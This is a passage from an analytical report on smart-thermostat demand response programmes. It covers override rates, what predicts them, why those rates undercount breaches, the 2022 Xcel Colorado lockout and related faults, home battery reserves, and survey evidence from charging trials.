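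Studies of summer 2019 found lower rates. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) found a rate of 12.9% across 6,389 North American thermostats, in events that lasted three hours on average. Bourg and colleagues cite a rate of 14.8% for California from the same study. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* (2022) found about 15% among 403 ecobee thermostats in a Southern California Edison programme that summer. By contrast, *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) found that users overrode 35% of events, using data from ecobee's Donate Your Data scheme, whose members share their thermostat records with researchers.

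The most detailed figures come from a much smaller pilot by Jackson County Rural Electric Membership Cooperative, a customer-owned utility in Indiana, which offered free ecobee thermostats to its broadband customers. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (Dayem and Mercier, 2021) reports average override rates of 13% over ten summer events in 2020 and 6% over eight events the next winter. In an older National Grid pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, and 10% did so for a three-hour one. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) cites those figures.

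Several large studies do not report an overall override rate. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a US national laboratory's study of about 5,000 ecobee homes, focuses on what predicts an override. Users TCP's *Encouraging customers to take up DR-enrolled smart thermostats* (2026) covers a trial with the Ontario utility Hydro One and measures only electricity use. ecobee publishes a participation rate for its Grid Resiliency programme, which a Business Wire press release puts at an average of 73% over 11 events. The release describes opt-out rates as low.

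| When | Programme or sample | Homes or thermostats | What the rate is a share of | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 or earlier | National Grid pilot, Massachusetts | Not given | Participants in one event | Up to 30% (8 hours), 10% (3 hours) | Kane and Sharma |
| Summer 2019 | Events across North America | 6,389 | Thermostats in events, all events together | 12.9% | Sarran and colleagues |
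| Summer 2019 | Californian events in the same study | Not given | As above | 14.8% | Bourg and colleagues |
| Summer 2019 | Southern California Edison | 403 | Participants in an event | About 15% | *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* |
| Published 2023 | ecobee data donors | Not given | Events | 35% | *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* |
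| Summer 2020 | Indiana cooperative | 41 to 122 | Thermostats sending data before the event | 13% (6% to 23%) | Dayem and Mercier |
| Winter 2020–21 | Indiana cooperative | 147 to 169 | As above | 6% (2% to 13%) | Dayem and Mercier |
| Summer 2024 | Peak Perks, Ontario | About 139,000 | All participants in one event | 14% to 33% | Huston and colleagues |
| Summer 2025 | ecobee Grid Resiliency | Over 143,000 | All event hours | None; 73% participation | Business Wire |
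| Published 2022 | US national laboratory sample | About 5,000 | – | No overall rate | *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* |
| Summer 2024 | Hydro One, Ontario | About 460 in the areas studied | – | None | Users TCP |
| 2022–2025 | Sacramento Municipal Utility District | 28,306 in 2025, plus 573 on a special tariff | – | None | Liddell and colleagues |
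| 2023–2025 | Olivine field tests, California | 63 | – | No overall rate | Bourg and colleagues |

Some of the spread comes from differences in definition. In Ontario, the IESO counts people as participants if they stayed in for most of an event. Its contractor, whose records supply the 14% to 33% figures, counts only those who left the thermostat alone, apparently until the last 15 minutes. If someone turns the cooling back up at 6 p.m. during an event from 4 to 7, the IESO counts them as a participant but the contractor counts them as having opted out. Similar choices may explain part of the gap between 12.9% and 35%, since researchers must decide whether to count changes made just before the event, one-degree changes, or switches from cooling to off as overrides.

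Most of these rates are above the 4% in the Canadian utility's randomised experiment, which also covered devices other than thermostats.

### What predicts an override

The link between heat and overrides is clearest in the largest dataset, in which Huston and colleagues found that override rates in 2024 rose strongly with outdoor temperature. The national laboratory's study lists both indoor and outdoor temperature among its predictors. Other factors can hide the effect in a small programme. On the hottest event afternoon in Indiana, when the temperature reached 90.8°F, users overrode only 6% of the thermostats, compared with 20% two days earlier at 89.6°F.

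Longer events also have more overrides, as the Worcester figures suggest and Sarran and colleagues confirm. One reason may be that people get more uncomfortable the longer they sit in a warm room. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a Northeastern University dissertation, concludes that this accumulated discomfort drives thermostat changes, as does daily routine. Someone who accepts 78°F at five o'clock may therefore find it intolerable by seven.

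Kane and Sharma analysed 27,764 ecobee thermostats and found that half of 2°F corrections came within about 30 minutes of the previous temperature change, and half of 8°F corrections within about 15 minutes. The degrees measure the occupant's correction, which is a proxy for discomfort. The analysis leaves out changes that people tolerated for more than two hours, and the data held too few demand response events to study separately. The findings support the idea that people react faster to bigger changes, but they don't show what share of people would override a rise of 4°F.

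Sarran and colleagues found that how often a household normally changes its setpoint and its previous experience of demand response were among the strongest predictors of overrides. The national laboratory's study found that a history of overrides was critical for predicting later ones. It also found that override rates differed greatly between building types and were generally highest in semi-detached houses.

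In the Indiana records, the share of thermostats overridden rose from 16% to 23% between events on consecutive days, 25 and 26 August 2020. Nearly all the overrides on the first day came during the event, but 21 of the 28 on the second day came before the event began. The share also rose, from 8% to 13%, in the winter's only pair of consecutive events. Households may have learned to act in advance, or some may never have undone the previous day's change, because a hold on an ecobee thermostat takes priority over a demand response event. Eighteen people overrode during the first August event, and any hold left in place overnight would appear the next day as an override made before the event.

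People also adjust their thermostats when no event is running, so every rate in the table may include changes that the event didn't cause. In Kane and Sharma's sample of people living alone, occupants changed the thermostat by hand an average of 0.9 times a day. Spread evenly over sixteen waking hours, that is about 0.17 changes in any three-hour window. About 58% of the changes in the cooling season increased energy use, so roughly one window in ten would contain a request for more cooling. The true share is lower, because the same people often make several changes in a row. Even so, ordinary adjustments could make up a good part of a 13% override rate.

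The Peak Perks design makes it possible to separate overrides caused by an event from manual changes that would have happened anyway. On event days, the evaluators randomly left some of the participants who shared their meter data out of the event as a control group. Comparing the rate of manual changes in the two groups over the same hours would show how many overrides the event caused.

### What happened to each command in 63 homes

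Olivine's field tests in California tracked the commands sent to thermostats. Between February 2023 and July 2025, the company ran 54 events totalling 126 hours of raised or lowered setpoints. It determined the result from readings taken every five minutes for one brand of thermostat, and from the final status each device reported for the other.

| Status | What happened | What the status leaves open |
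|---|---|---|
| Completed | The thermostat kept to the event until the end | Whether anyone was at home, or minded |
| Partial opt-out | Someone or something changed the setpoint or mode before the end | Who made the change, and why |
| Rejected | The thermostat was in the wrong mode, such as off or heating during a cooling event | Whether the household meant to refuse |
| No response | No status came back, usually because the thermostat had lost its Wi-Fi connection | Everything about the home |

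A change of mode counts as a partial opt-out, so someone who switches off the air conditioner when leaving the house falls in the same category as someone who is too hot.

Most of the households that kept rejecting commands used their smart thermostats like ordinary ones, adjusting them or turning them off by hand. Thermostats with a schedule rejected far fewer commands. Rejections became rarer in hotter weather because more thermostats were in cooling mode, while the share of opt-outs stayed about the same. This conflicts with the Ontario finding that overrides increase in hot weather. The Ontario evidence is stronger because it comes from more than 2,000 times as many homes.

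Bourg and colleagues also tested precooling, in which the thermostat cools the house just before an event so that it has further to warm up. Utilities' evaluations often claim that this keeps people comfortable and reduces overrides, but the Californian ones Bourg and colleagues reviewed had no data on device responses to support the claim. In summer 2025, Olivine ran events with and without precooling on alternate days. With precooling, fewer thermostats completed the events and slightly more people overrode the events.

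The larger temperature swing is the likely reason. A house that normally sits at 74°F would have a setpoint of 72°F during precooling and 77°F during the event, a jump of 5°F instead of the 3°F it would have without precooling. Participants told interviewers they were more sensitive to the warmth after precooling, and most overrides came during the event rather than during precooling. People who overrode also tended to set the thermostat about a degree cooler than it had been before the event. With so few homes, the result is only weak evidence that precooling causes overrides, but it casts doubt on the claim that precooling prevents them.

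The worst results came in May 2025, when Olivine tried to follow electricity prices more closely. It sent a new command at the start of each hour, with larger adjustments in the more expensive hours. Participants received up to seven notices during one control period. No thermostat completed every command on any test day.

Bourg and colleagues attribute the score of zero to tiredness with the notices and general dissatisfaction. The difficulty of completing several commands doesn't fully explain it, because even if each of five commands had only an 80% chance of running to the end, about a third of thermostats should have completed all five. The mild May weather probably added rejections, and a new hourly command may have cut short the one before it, which would look like a failure even if nobody touched the thermostat. The researchers left the season out of their estimates of energy savings,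 so those estimates describe only the schedules that people tolerated better.

### How 15% of thermostats can cost half the savings

Some researchers describe overrides as far more damaging than one would expect from the override rates. Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* that direct-control programmes lose nearly half of their potential load reduction to overrides. They cite two papers, but Kane and Sharma's does not contain that figure, and the one by Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner is about people who override their own schedules. The closest measured match is the study of 403 Edison thermostats, which estimated that overrides by about 15% of participants reduced cooling savings by 50%.

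Those two numbers can both be right because an override cancels the saving and also, for a while, raises the home's power use above what it would have been without the event. The house has warmed up by the time someone turns the thermostat back down, so the air conditioner runs hard to cool it again.

Suppose that in the last hour of an event, each home that doesn't override saves 0.4 kW, and each home that has recently overridden uses 1.5 kW more than normal. With 100 homes and no overrides, the operator gets a 40 kW reduction. If 15 homes override, the other 85 save 34 kW but the 15 use an extra 22.5 kW, which leaves a reduction of 11.5 kW, 71% less than with no overrides. In the study of the Edison thermostats, the loss from overrides was smallest in the first hour, and by the last hour the homes were using more power than if there had been no event.

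Over a whole event, though, a loss of 50% is hard to reach. If a share s of homes override from the start, each home that stays in saves S, and each that overrides uses an extra E, the share of the saving lost is

> s × (1 + E ÷ S)

If 15% of homes override, a 50% loss of savings requires each of them to use about 2.3 times as much extra energy as each other home saves. If the other homes each save 2 kWh over three hours, each overriding home would have to use about 4.7 kWh extra. A 3 kW air conditioner that would normally run half the time can use at most 4.5 kWh extra in three hours, even if it runs nonstop. A 50% loss is easier to reach on mild days, when savings are smaller, and in longer events, whose late hours add little to the savings. But for an ordinary three-hour event on a hot day, half is probably near the upper limit.

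Sarran and colleagues studied about sixteen times as many thermostats and found that the share of the expected reduction lost was of the same order as the override rate. Bourg and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two percentages are equal, at about 15% in California. The teams treated the extra cooling after an override differently, which may explain part of the gap. The claim that overrides eliminate nearly half the savings rests on a modelled result for 403 homes, and the larger study doesn't support it as a general rule.

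Overrides also reduce an operator's capacity credit. The Edison study measured this as effective load carrying capability, the dependable capacity the programme added to the grid, which fell from 34% to 25%, a relative drop of about 26%. The effect of the same overrides can therefore be reported as 15%, 26% or 50%, depending on whether someone measures thermostats, reliability or energy.

Measured savings in Ontario's Peak Perks programme were 60% of what the contractor had reported, but this gap does not support the "nearly half" claim. Huston and colleagues found that the gap did not follow the override rate from event to event, and the contractor's figures already included people who had overridden. The contractor had estimated savings from running times, assuming that every air conditioner draws 3.5 kW, while the evaluators used whole-house meters.

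### Sacramento's attempt at a flat four hours

Liddell and colleagues evaluated four summers of the Sacramento utility's thermostat programme, which called between 6 and 15 events a year. The utility staggers start times because savings fade during an event and California credits a programme only for its weakest hour. Its planning software also can't represent a resource whose output changes from hour to hour.

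When all the homes started together in the four-hour events of 2024, the average reduction was 1.32 kW per home in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. Staggering the start times raised the worst hour to 0.48 kW but lowered the event average from 0.70 to 0.54 kW. Across the 21,711 homes on the standard plan that year, the worst-hour gain would add about 3 MW of creditable capacity, even though the homes saved less energy overall. Liddell and colleagues point out that the demand for a flat reduction comes from the rules and the software rather than from the grid.

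In 2025 the utility chose the start times itself for one event, using each home's past behaviour. It put homes that had saved energy in the first two hours of an earlier event, but none in the third, into a two-hour group. This shortens the event for people who tend to override early, which is kinder than removing them. It also shortens the event for homes where nobody objected and the air conditioner restarted at the new setpoint, because the utility sorted homes by energy use and not by overrides. Savings in the weakest hour were no higher than in the comparison group, which was not a random sample, and average savings were lower.

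The utility could not tell how much of the decline in savings came from overrides. The reduction among Hydro One's customers also shrank, from 35% in the first hour to 20% in the third, and Users TCP could not separate the causes either. In Sacramento, customers who paid an extra 50 cents per kWh during events saved about twice as much in the fourth hour as the others. They may have overridden less, but they may also have had better-insulated homes or turned off other appliances. The Sacramento utility had mostly recruited people whose bills would go down on that tariff anyway.

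Customer surveys before and after the season were favourable. Fewer than 18% of respondents were dissatisfied with any of 18 aspects of the programme, and 6% of those on the standard plan and 4% of those on the special tariff said they were unlikely to stay. Satisfaction hardly differed between the two groups, which is some evidence that the higher price did not make events feel harsher. But the surveys measured opinions of the whole programme, including payments, so a satisfied customer may still have found one afternoon unbearable.

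### Why an override rate is a poor count of breaches

A household that overrides an agreed adjustment has successfully used its right to refuse. If 30% of homes override on a hot day and every one of them gets its own temperature back, there may have been no breach. But an operator that set its thermostats to block overrides could report an override rate of zero on the day it broke the most limits.

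A manual change also does not reliably show that people think they are opting out. In the Peak Perks survey, 18% of respondents with ecobee thermostats said they had opted out of an event, yet 38% said they had adjusted their thermostats to stay comfortable during one, which counts as opting out in the logs. Many of them probably did not know that turning down the temperature counted. Among owners of Google's Nest thermostats, only 2% said they had opted out. Fewer than 90 people with either brand answered most of these questions, so the percentages are rough.

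People cannot override a change if they are away or don't notice it. If 13% of the Indiana thermostats were overridden while about 90% of homes were occupied, the rate among occupied homes was about 14%. Had only half the homes been occupied, as might happen on a normal working afternoon, the same rate among occupied homes would have given an overall rate of about 7%.

Méndez and colleagues studied 1,263 Californian homes over nine years and found that 63% kept the factory schedules and did not change their temperature settings even during the 2020 pandemic. They recommend enrolling such homes in direct control by default, with the right to opt out. People in these homes can still adjust the thermostat by hand, and some surely do. But if a programme enrols mostly such households, a low override rate will be weak evidence that the events suit them.

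Some counts exclude thermostats that go offline. Dayem and Mercier calculated their rates using only thermostats that were sending data before each event. That is reasonable for measuring how people react to control, since an unreachable thermostat can't be controlled. But it leaves out anyone who disconnected the thermostat to escape the events, which is a firmer refusal than an override. By contrast, the 27% missing from ecobee's 73% participation figure could include overrides, lost connections and air conditioners that were switched off, so the figure can't be used to check the press release's description of low opt-out rates.

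Utilities remove customers who override often, which can greatly lower a programme's override rate. Suppose a programme has 1,000 homes, of which 100 override half of all events and the other 900 override 5%. Its override rate is 9.5%. If the utility removes those 100 homes, the rate falls to 5%, even though the utility has not changed any settings and the remaining customers are no more comfortable than before. Bourg and colleagues suspect that removals also help explain why utilities report larger savings per home than their own tests found.

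Removing customers who always refuse events may spare them a programme that doesn't suit them, and a utility has little reason to keep paying them. Utilities can also select customers before they join. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* sorts users into "compliant" and "non-compliant" from their general habits, without any record of past events, so that utilities can concentrate on the first group. Alternatively, utilities can fit events to each household. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* uses more than 151,000 thermostat interactions to predict how this would affect overrides and savings.

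Thermostat logs could support a more direct measure, because they also record the setpoint during each event. An analyst could count the thermostats that went beyond the largest change the customer had agreed to. Dayem and Mercier came close to this when they compared the adjustments with each household's setting on ecobee's scale from 1 (gentlest) to 5. In summer, events raised the temperature by 3°F in the typical home on setting 1, but by only 2°F in homes on setting 2. In winter, events lowered the heating by 3°F in households that had apparently switched the feature off, compared with 1°F in those on setting 1. The groups were small, and the pilot had not promised anyone a particular number of degrees, so these may not be breaches. But people who had asked for the least interference sometimes got more of it than other households, and the average override rates of 13% and 6% don't show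 this.

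## Lockouts, surprise adjustments and faults

On 30 August 2022, an electricity company in Colorado blocked overrides in about 22,000 homes. An override rate does not capture this kind of breach. Evidence about such days comes mostly from news reports, company statements and regulatory filings, which can establish that a failure happened, and often how, but are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

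### Colorado, 30 August 2022

The company was Xcel Energy, whose AC Rewards programme paid Colorado households $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse that describes a normal summer, 2020, when Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours. Each event raised the setpoint by 4°F after two hours of precooling.

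On the day of the lockout, temperatures around Denver climbed into the 90s and a power plant unit in Pueblo failed. Xcel adjusted the thermostats and, for the first time in the programme's six years, also stopped people from changing them back for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's house in Arvada, but the screen showed that an "energy emergency" had locked the temperature. Talarico had seen similar messages before and had always been able to override them, but this time the thermostat stayed at "78 or 79".

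An ordinary event would have produced that temperature in a house normally kept at 74 or 75°F, but the lock on the thermostat was new. Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F. The lock alone can't explain this, because a thermostat set to 79°F keeps the air conditioner running in a house at 88°F. Those homes may have had weak air conditioners or some other fault.

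9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that 22,190 of Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers were enrolled in the programme. The "22,000 locked out" in the headlines was therefore practically everyone enrolled, or about 1.5% of Xcel's customers in the state. The figure probably came from the membership list, not from a count of thermostats that received the command. Some thermostats would have been offline, and many people were out or didn't mind.

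The number of households that tried to refuse and couldn't is smaller. In Guidehouse's surveys after events in 2020, 20% of respondents reported opting out. The same share of 22,190 households is about 4,400. The actual number could be well above that because the day was hot, or below it because people who answer surveys may pay more attention to events than those who don't.

The same estimate gives a rough idea of how much the lock helped the grid. If each home saved 0.7 kW, the average in Sacramento's four-hour events of 2024, then 4,400 overrides would have raised demand on Xcel's grid by about 3 megawatts. If each of those air conditioners had also drawn an extra 1.5 kW to cool a warm house, the increase would have been nearly 10 megawatts. That is small for a utility of Xcel's size, but it can matter on a day when the alternative might be rotating blackouts.

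Xcel told 9NEWS that it was not selling power out of state that day. This is the company's own account, but it fits the plant failure and the weather, and nothing in the coverage suggests a trading motive. Xcel seems to have imposed the lockout to support the grid, but it was still deliberate, unlike the faults described below.

### What Xcel's customers had agreed to

Talarico told Denver7 that he had no idea Xcel could lock the thermostat. Whether he should have known depends on which document he read.

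| Document | Date | Customer's right to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Xcel's terms for Minnesota | 2019 | Can opt out of "most Events" |
| Xcel's rules as 9NEWS reported them | Just after the lockout | Can opt out at any time, except in rare system emergencies |
| Enrolment page for Xcel customers, with EnergyHub as the contact | Undated | Can "opt out of any event, any time" |
| Google's page for Xcel customers with Nest thermostats | Undated | Can stop at any time by changing the temperature |

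The Minnesota terms come from Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), a reply to South Dakota's utility regulator. They call the events that customers can leave "Voluntary Events", so a careful reader could work out that lockouts were possible in other events. EnergyHub's page has no such exception and adds that members stay "in complete control". Google mentions that "critical" events can come at any hour, but not that an owner might be unable to leave one.

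The enrolment page mentions Nest thermostats, which Xcel admitted to the programme only in the third quarter of 2022, so it was probably written around the time of the lockout or later. Either Xcel had stopped blocking overrides by then, or its partner was still advertising a right to override that Xcel had shown to be conditional.

Regulatory pressure on a utility can also work against users. South Dakota's staff asked why Xcel should pay a rebate to customers who could always opt out, which is a reasonable question from the point of view of other ratepayers, who help fund the rebates. Xcel replied that it tracked opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused them, or remove those customers.

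Xcel also had warning that members knew little about events. Guidehouse's evaluation, finished in September 2021, found that people generally learned of an event while it was happening, from the thermostat's screen or because the house got warmer. Most new members expected advance notice through the thermostat's app or by email, but Xcel sent no emails. Guidehouse recommended that Xcel give more notice, explain more clearly why and how often events happen, and "promote customer control of devices" in its marketing. In April 2022, four and a half months before the lockout, Xcel announced that it would improve its communications about events that year.

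Whether the lockout was a breach therefore depends on what each household had understood. The records don't show which of the 22,190 households knew of the emergency exception and which thought they could always refuse, but Guidehouse's findings suggest that the second group was large.

### People who said they had never joined

Denver7 followed up about a week later, after several viewers emailed to complain. Thomas Nunley found his thermostat locked and told the station that he had never signed up or received any reward. When he called Xcel, nobody could speak to him, and more than a week later nobody had called back.

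Nunley may have been right, and Xcel or its contractor may have enrolled the wrong device. Alternatively, someone else in the house may have signed up, or he may have clicked through an offer without taking it in. Guidehouse had found that some new members weren't sure whether they had managed to enrol. It advised Xcel to send a confirmation email and to explain the difference between AC Rewards, an older programme called Saver's Switch, and the energy-saving features that thermostat makers run themselves, which customers evidently confused.

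When Lisa Bledsoe's house in Greeley reached 80°F on the day of the lockout, she thought the air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a repair visit. The technician found nothing wrong and turned it on. Bledsoe then learned from Xcel that she was not in AC Rewards but had joined Saver's Switch about ten years earlier. That programme uses a switch to cycle the air conditioner off and on, and it had done so for several hours that Saturday without warning.

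It is unclear whether the switch also caused the warm Tuesday. Arkansas Power and Light's customers often faced the same uncertainty half a century ago. Consent also becomes outdated when a house changes owners. According to Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), most of the roughly 4,700 switches it installed in the first nine months of that year replaced ones from before 2005, and some of those houses must have changed owners since the original switches were installed.

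Members can also blame the programme for something it didn't do. Guidehouse sent some of them a placebo survey on a day with no event, and nearly half of those who answered still reported a change in comfort.

### Has it happened again?

Xcel's quarterly report with the switch figures covers July to September 2022, when the lockout happened, but does not mention it. For a pricing programme with 35 business customers, Xcel reported eight events and the months in which they fell. For AC Rewards, it reported more than 6,300 new participants since January, over 1,000 of whom joined through the addition of Nest. Perhaps a quarter of the people locked out had therefore joined that year and had little experience of normal events.

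Emmett Romine, the Xcel vice president who answered Denver7's questions, agreed that customers should get better notice and expected Xcel to use the programmes more often as summers got hotter.

The next well-documented emergency came on 7 August 2025. Xcel Energy (2025) asked Coloradans to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 to 10 p.m., warned of possible rotating outages of up to an hour, and announced that it was activating AC Rewards and Saver's Switch. The causes were again heat and a plant outage, according to *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature. The briefing lists AC Rewards among the programmes for people who cut their use voluntarily, but neither it nor Xcel's announcement said whether members could override the controls that day. Xcel may have locked members out again, or it may have gone through a similar emergency without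 doing so, which would make the 2022 lockout look less necessary.

A video that spread in August 2026 seemed to describe a third case. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) reports a woman's account that her thermostat was at 79°F and warned that she was "not allowed" to lower it because the regional grid was stressed. The Daily Dot could not verify the account. An X account posted the video on 12 August, but it may be older. The woman speaks in the past tense, and the temperature matches the one in Talarico's account from 2022, so she could be describing a new lockout, the old one, or an ordinary event with a stern message.

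### Texas, June 2021

A year before the Colorado lockout, people in Texas could override the change, but some didn't know they had given anyone permission to make it.

In mid-June 2021, during a heatwave and a run of plant outages, Texas's main grid operator asked residents to use less electricity. KHOU, a Houston television station, reported that a family in Deer Park woke from an afternoon nap to a hot house and found the thermostat at 78°F. The father learned that the thermostat was enrolled in a programme called Smart Savers Texas and unenrolled it. EnergyHub, which later ran the Washington car-charging trial, operated the programme. The programme raised setpoints by up to 4°F, and owners who enrolled were entered in a prize draw for money off their electricity bills.

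Power companies could adjust only smart thermostats that had been enrolled first, though reports in this period often gave the impression that they could adjust any of them. Latin Post's *Colorado Residents Got Thermostats Locked at 78 Degrees* (2022) recounts earlier complaints from residents that someone had "mysteriously overridden" their thermostats, and adds that they later turned out to be in Smart Savers Texas. Their confusion was about consent, and EnergyHub's terms help explain it.

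Under one version of EnergyHub's terms for the Texas grid, written for thermostats connected to Alarm.com security systems, a person consents by submitting an application. This authorises EnergyHub, Alarm.com and the thermostat supplier to send emails about the programme and exchange data to check eligibility. Another version says participation runs through a winter and a summer season every year, an arrangement that does not require households to confirm their consent each summer. Neither version is dated, so the wording in force in June 2021 may have been different.

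A household could therefore join the programme in a few taps, thinking mostly about the prize, and first feel the effect much later, on a hot afternoon. The person who signed up might not be the one at home with the children. The household had agreed to a temperature rise of up to 4°F, which anyone could cancel at the thermostat, but it may have thought it was entering a competition. Because the override worked, this was not strictly a breach, and the harm ended when someone noticed.

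Someone who puts a thermostat on hold at 74°F may assume that this blocks automated adjustments. On ecobee's thermostats it does, but EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions* for another Texas programme, in San Antonio, allow some events to go ahead despite the hold. The occupant can still cancel, but has to do so for each event.

### The Nest failures and other faults

In the winter of 2015–16, a fault shut down Nest thermostats in cold weather, and they stopped signalling furnaces to maintain the temperatures their owners had set. Nest traced the fault to a software update it had sent out in December. The bug stayed hidden for about two weeks and then drained the thermostats' batteries.

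Nick Bilton, a New York Times columnist who woke up in a cold house that January, wrote that to fix the thermostat, owners had to take it off the wall, charge it with a USB cable, put it back and press a series of buttons. Nest announced that it had solved the problem for 99.5% of its customers, a figure that doesn't show how many thermostats had failed.

This was worse for residents than the Colorado lockout, because a locked thermostat still cooled the house to 79°F, whereas a dead one can let a house freeze. Ordinary thermostats can also run out of battery, but they do so one at a time, over years, rather than within the same fortnight.

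More recent failures have come from the servers that devices depend on. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud service interrupted thousands of apps. Some owners of Eight Sleep mattress covers, which heat or cool a bed to a chosen temperature, couldn't change the temperature until the service came back. The company then added Bluetooth control that works without its servers. The covers aren't part of any demand response programme, but many thermostats and chargers also take commands through remote servers.

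Companies can also withdraw a function on purpose. In the same month, Google ended app control for the first two generations of Nest's main thermostat. Owners could still change the temperature with the dial on the wall, but no longer by phone. This was a commercial decision about old products. It belongs in a different category from the 2015 bug, which also cut off phone control, because a company can fix a bug without reversing a decision.

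Fixing OVO's software would prevent a repeat of the fault that dropped drivers from the British charging trial, but a software fix would not have prevented the Colorado lockout, because the lock was an intended feature.

### Home batteries and the reserve

A home battery's limit is easier to enforce than a temperature limit. The owner sets a reserve, a share of the charge to keep for power cuts, and the software stops discharging the battery when the charge falls to that level.

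Under Renewable Battery Connect, a programme for batteries such as the Powerwall, Xcel can call up to 60 three-hour events a year, according to Tesla's *Energy Support*. The battery prioritises charging before an event. During the event, it sends out power until the event ends, the owner opts out, or the charge falls to the "VPP Event Backup Reserve" (VPP stands for virtual power plant).

As described, this is a hard constraint. It can still fail to protect the charge an owner meant to keep if the reserve for events is a different setting from the one for ordinary days. Suppose a household keeps 70% of a 13.5 kWh battery for power cuts but has left the event reserve at 20%. An event can then take the battery from 9.45 kWh down to 2.7 kWh. If the power fails that evening and the house needs half a kilowatt for the fridge, lights and internet, the battery lasts about five and a half hours instead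 of nineteen. The software would have stayed within its limit, but the owner would reasonably feel that it had drained the reserve.

The timing matters because utilities call events when the grid is short of power, and outages are more likely on those days. In August 2025, Xcel warned of outages lasting up to an hour, which 2.7 kWh would easily cover. A storm or wildfire that took down lines on the same day could cause a longer outage, which 2.7 kWh might not cover.

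If a company's server checks the battery's reserve and sends the command to stop, losing the internet connection during an event could also drain the reserve, because the battery may keep discharging. A battery that checks the reserve itself will stop at the right level even when offline.

### Why thousands of homes fail at once

In each case above, a single command, update or server reached every home, so the homes failed together. The trials of managed charging could not have revealed this pattern.

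Suppose a company calls ten events a year for six years, and in the long run a home can expect a lockout in one event out of 60. If lockouts hit homes independently, about 370 of 22,000 homes would be locked in every event, and the company would discover the problem at the first one. If one command locks every home, the long-run average is the same, but the first 59 events might pass with no lockouts and the 60th might lock all 22,000 homes. In that case, five years without a lockout would be weak evidence that the sixth will have none.

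Statisticians measure this with the correlation between homes, written ρ, which is 0 if homes fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The effective size of a sample of n homes in one event is

> n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 1, the whole event counts as a single observation, however many homes took part. Even with ρ = 0.01, 22,000 homes provide only about as much information about the failure rate as 100 independent ones.

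The Colorado case can't be turned into a rate. If Xcel had called about 60 events, one lockout is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 9% of events. Counting homes instead of events adds almost no information. Events are probably the wrong denominator anyway. Xcel locked the thermostats because a power plant had failed during a heatwave, so it would be more useful to know how often it blocks overrides in emergencies, and there have been few of those.

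Because lockouts depend on the weather, they happen on the hottest days, when more people want to refuse adjustments and some, such as the very old, may need to. Random faults would occur mostly on mild days, when a few degrees hardly matter. The Nest bug wasn't linked to the weather, but it happened in January, so it also came at a bad time for users.

Companies can limit how many homes a faulty update affects at once by sending it to a small group first. That works only if they wait longer than the fault takes to appear, and the Nest fault took about two weeks. A lock ordered in an emergency is harder to send out in stages, because the operator wants it to reach every home at once.

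### How a lockout becomes news

News stories about broken limits depend on people who noticed the problem and were willing to talk about it. Denver7 asks its viewers for tips, and its follow-up grew out of emails from upset people. Members who were out that day, or who saw the message and didn't mind, had no reason to write in.

Other outlets then repeated the story without adding evidence. Fox Business' *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather* repeated Denver7's figure of 22,000. American Experiment's *Thousands of Xcel Energy customers locked out of their thermostats*, from a conservative policy group in Minnesota, reprinted Talarico's remarks word for word. Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) put Xcel's Colorado customers at 1.3 million instead of 1.5 million. A search for lockouts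 would return many articles, but nearly all of them would be about the same afternoon and the same man in Arvada.

Reports of lockouts tend to lose their caveats as they are repeated. The day after the 2026 video appeared on X, KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) stated as fact that Xcel's programme had blocked a woman from going below 79°F. KPRC AM 950's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026) did the same, in an item tagged as AI-assisted that a sister station in Syracuse also carried. Of these outlets, only the Daily Dot, which had the same video, told readers it couldn't confirm the story.

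Lockouts also make better news stories than most other breaches. They give reporters a message on a screen to photograph, a large company to blame and a five-figure number for the headline. A car that is 7 kWh short at 07:00 is less newsworthy, and its driver may blame a loose plug. OVO's fault affected 725 drivers for a month, and it became public through a long technical report on a trial. Press coverage therefore likely includes most of the large lockouts but very few of the small, scattered failures, which could add up to more breaches overall.

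## Surveys, interviews and complaint records

Surveys, interviews and complaints may reveal small failures that newspapers don't cover. Participants can also report things that a log can't record, such as whether they minded, or whether they knew that anyone was controlling the device. The largest recent survey comes from CrowdFlex, the British trial in which OVO and Ohme paid drivers to plug in more often.

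### Satisfied drivers, some of them anxious

NESO's *CrowdFlex Availability Summer Trial 2025* (2025) reports a survey sent to more than 19,000 participants, excluding the control group. NESO analysed 6,923 replies, a response rate of 36%. About 80% of respondents were positive about the trial, 17% were neutral and fewer than 3% were negative.

The 80% figure mostly measures whether drivers liked the deal. Among the positive respondents, 65% said they liked receiving money for something they were doing anyway. NESO did not tell drivers when events took place, so few could have judged how the software behaved during one.

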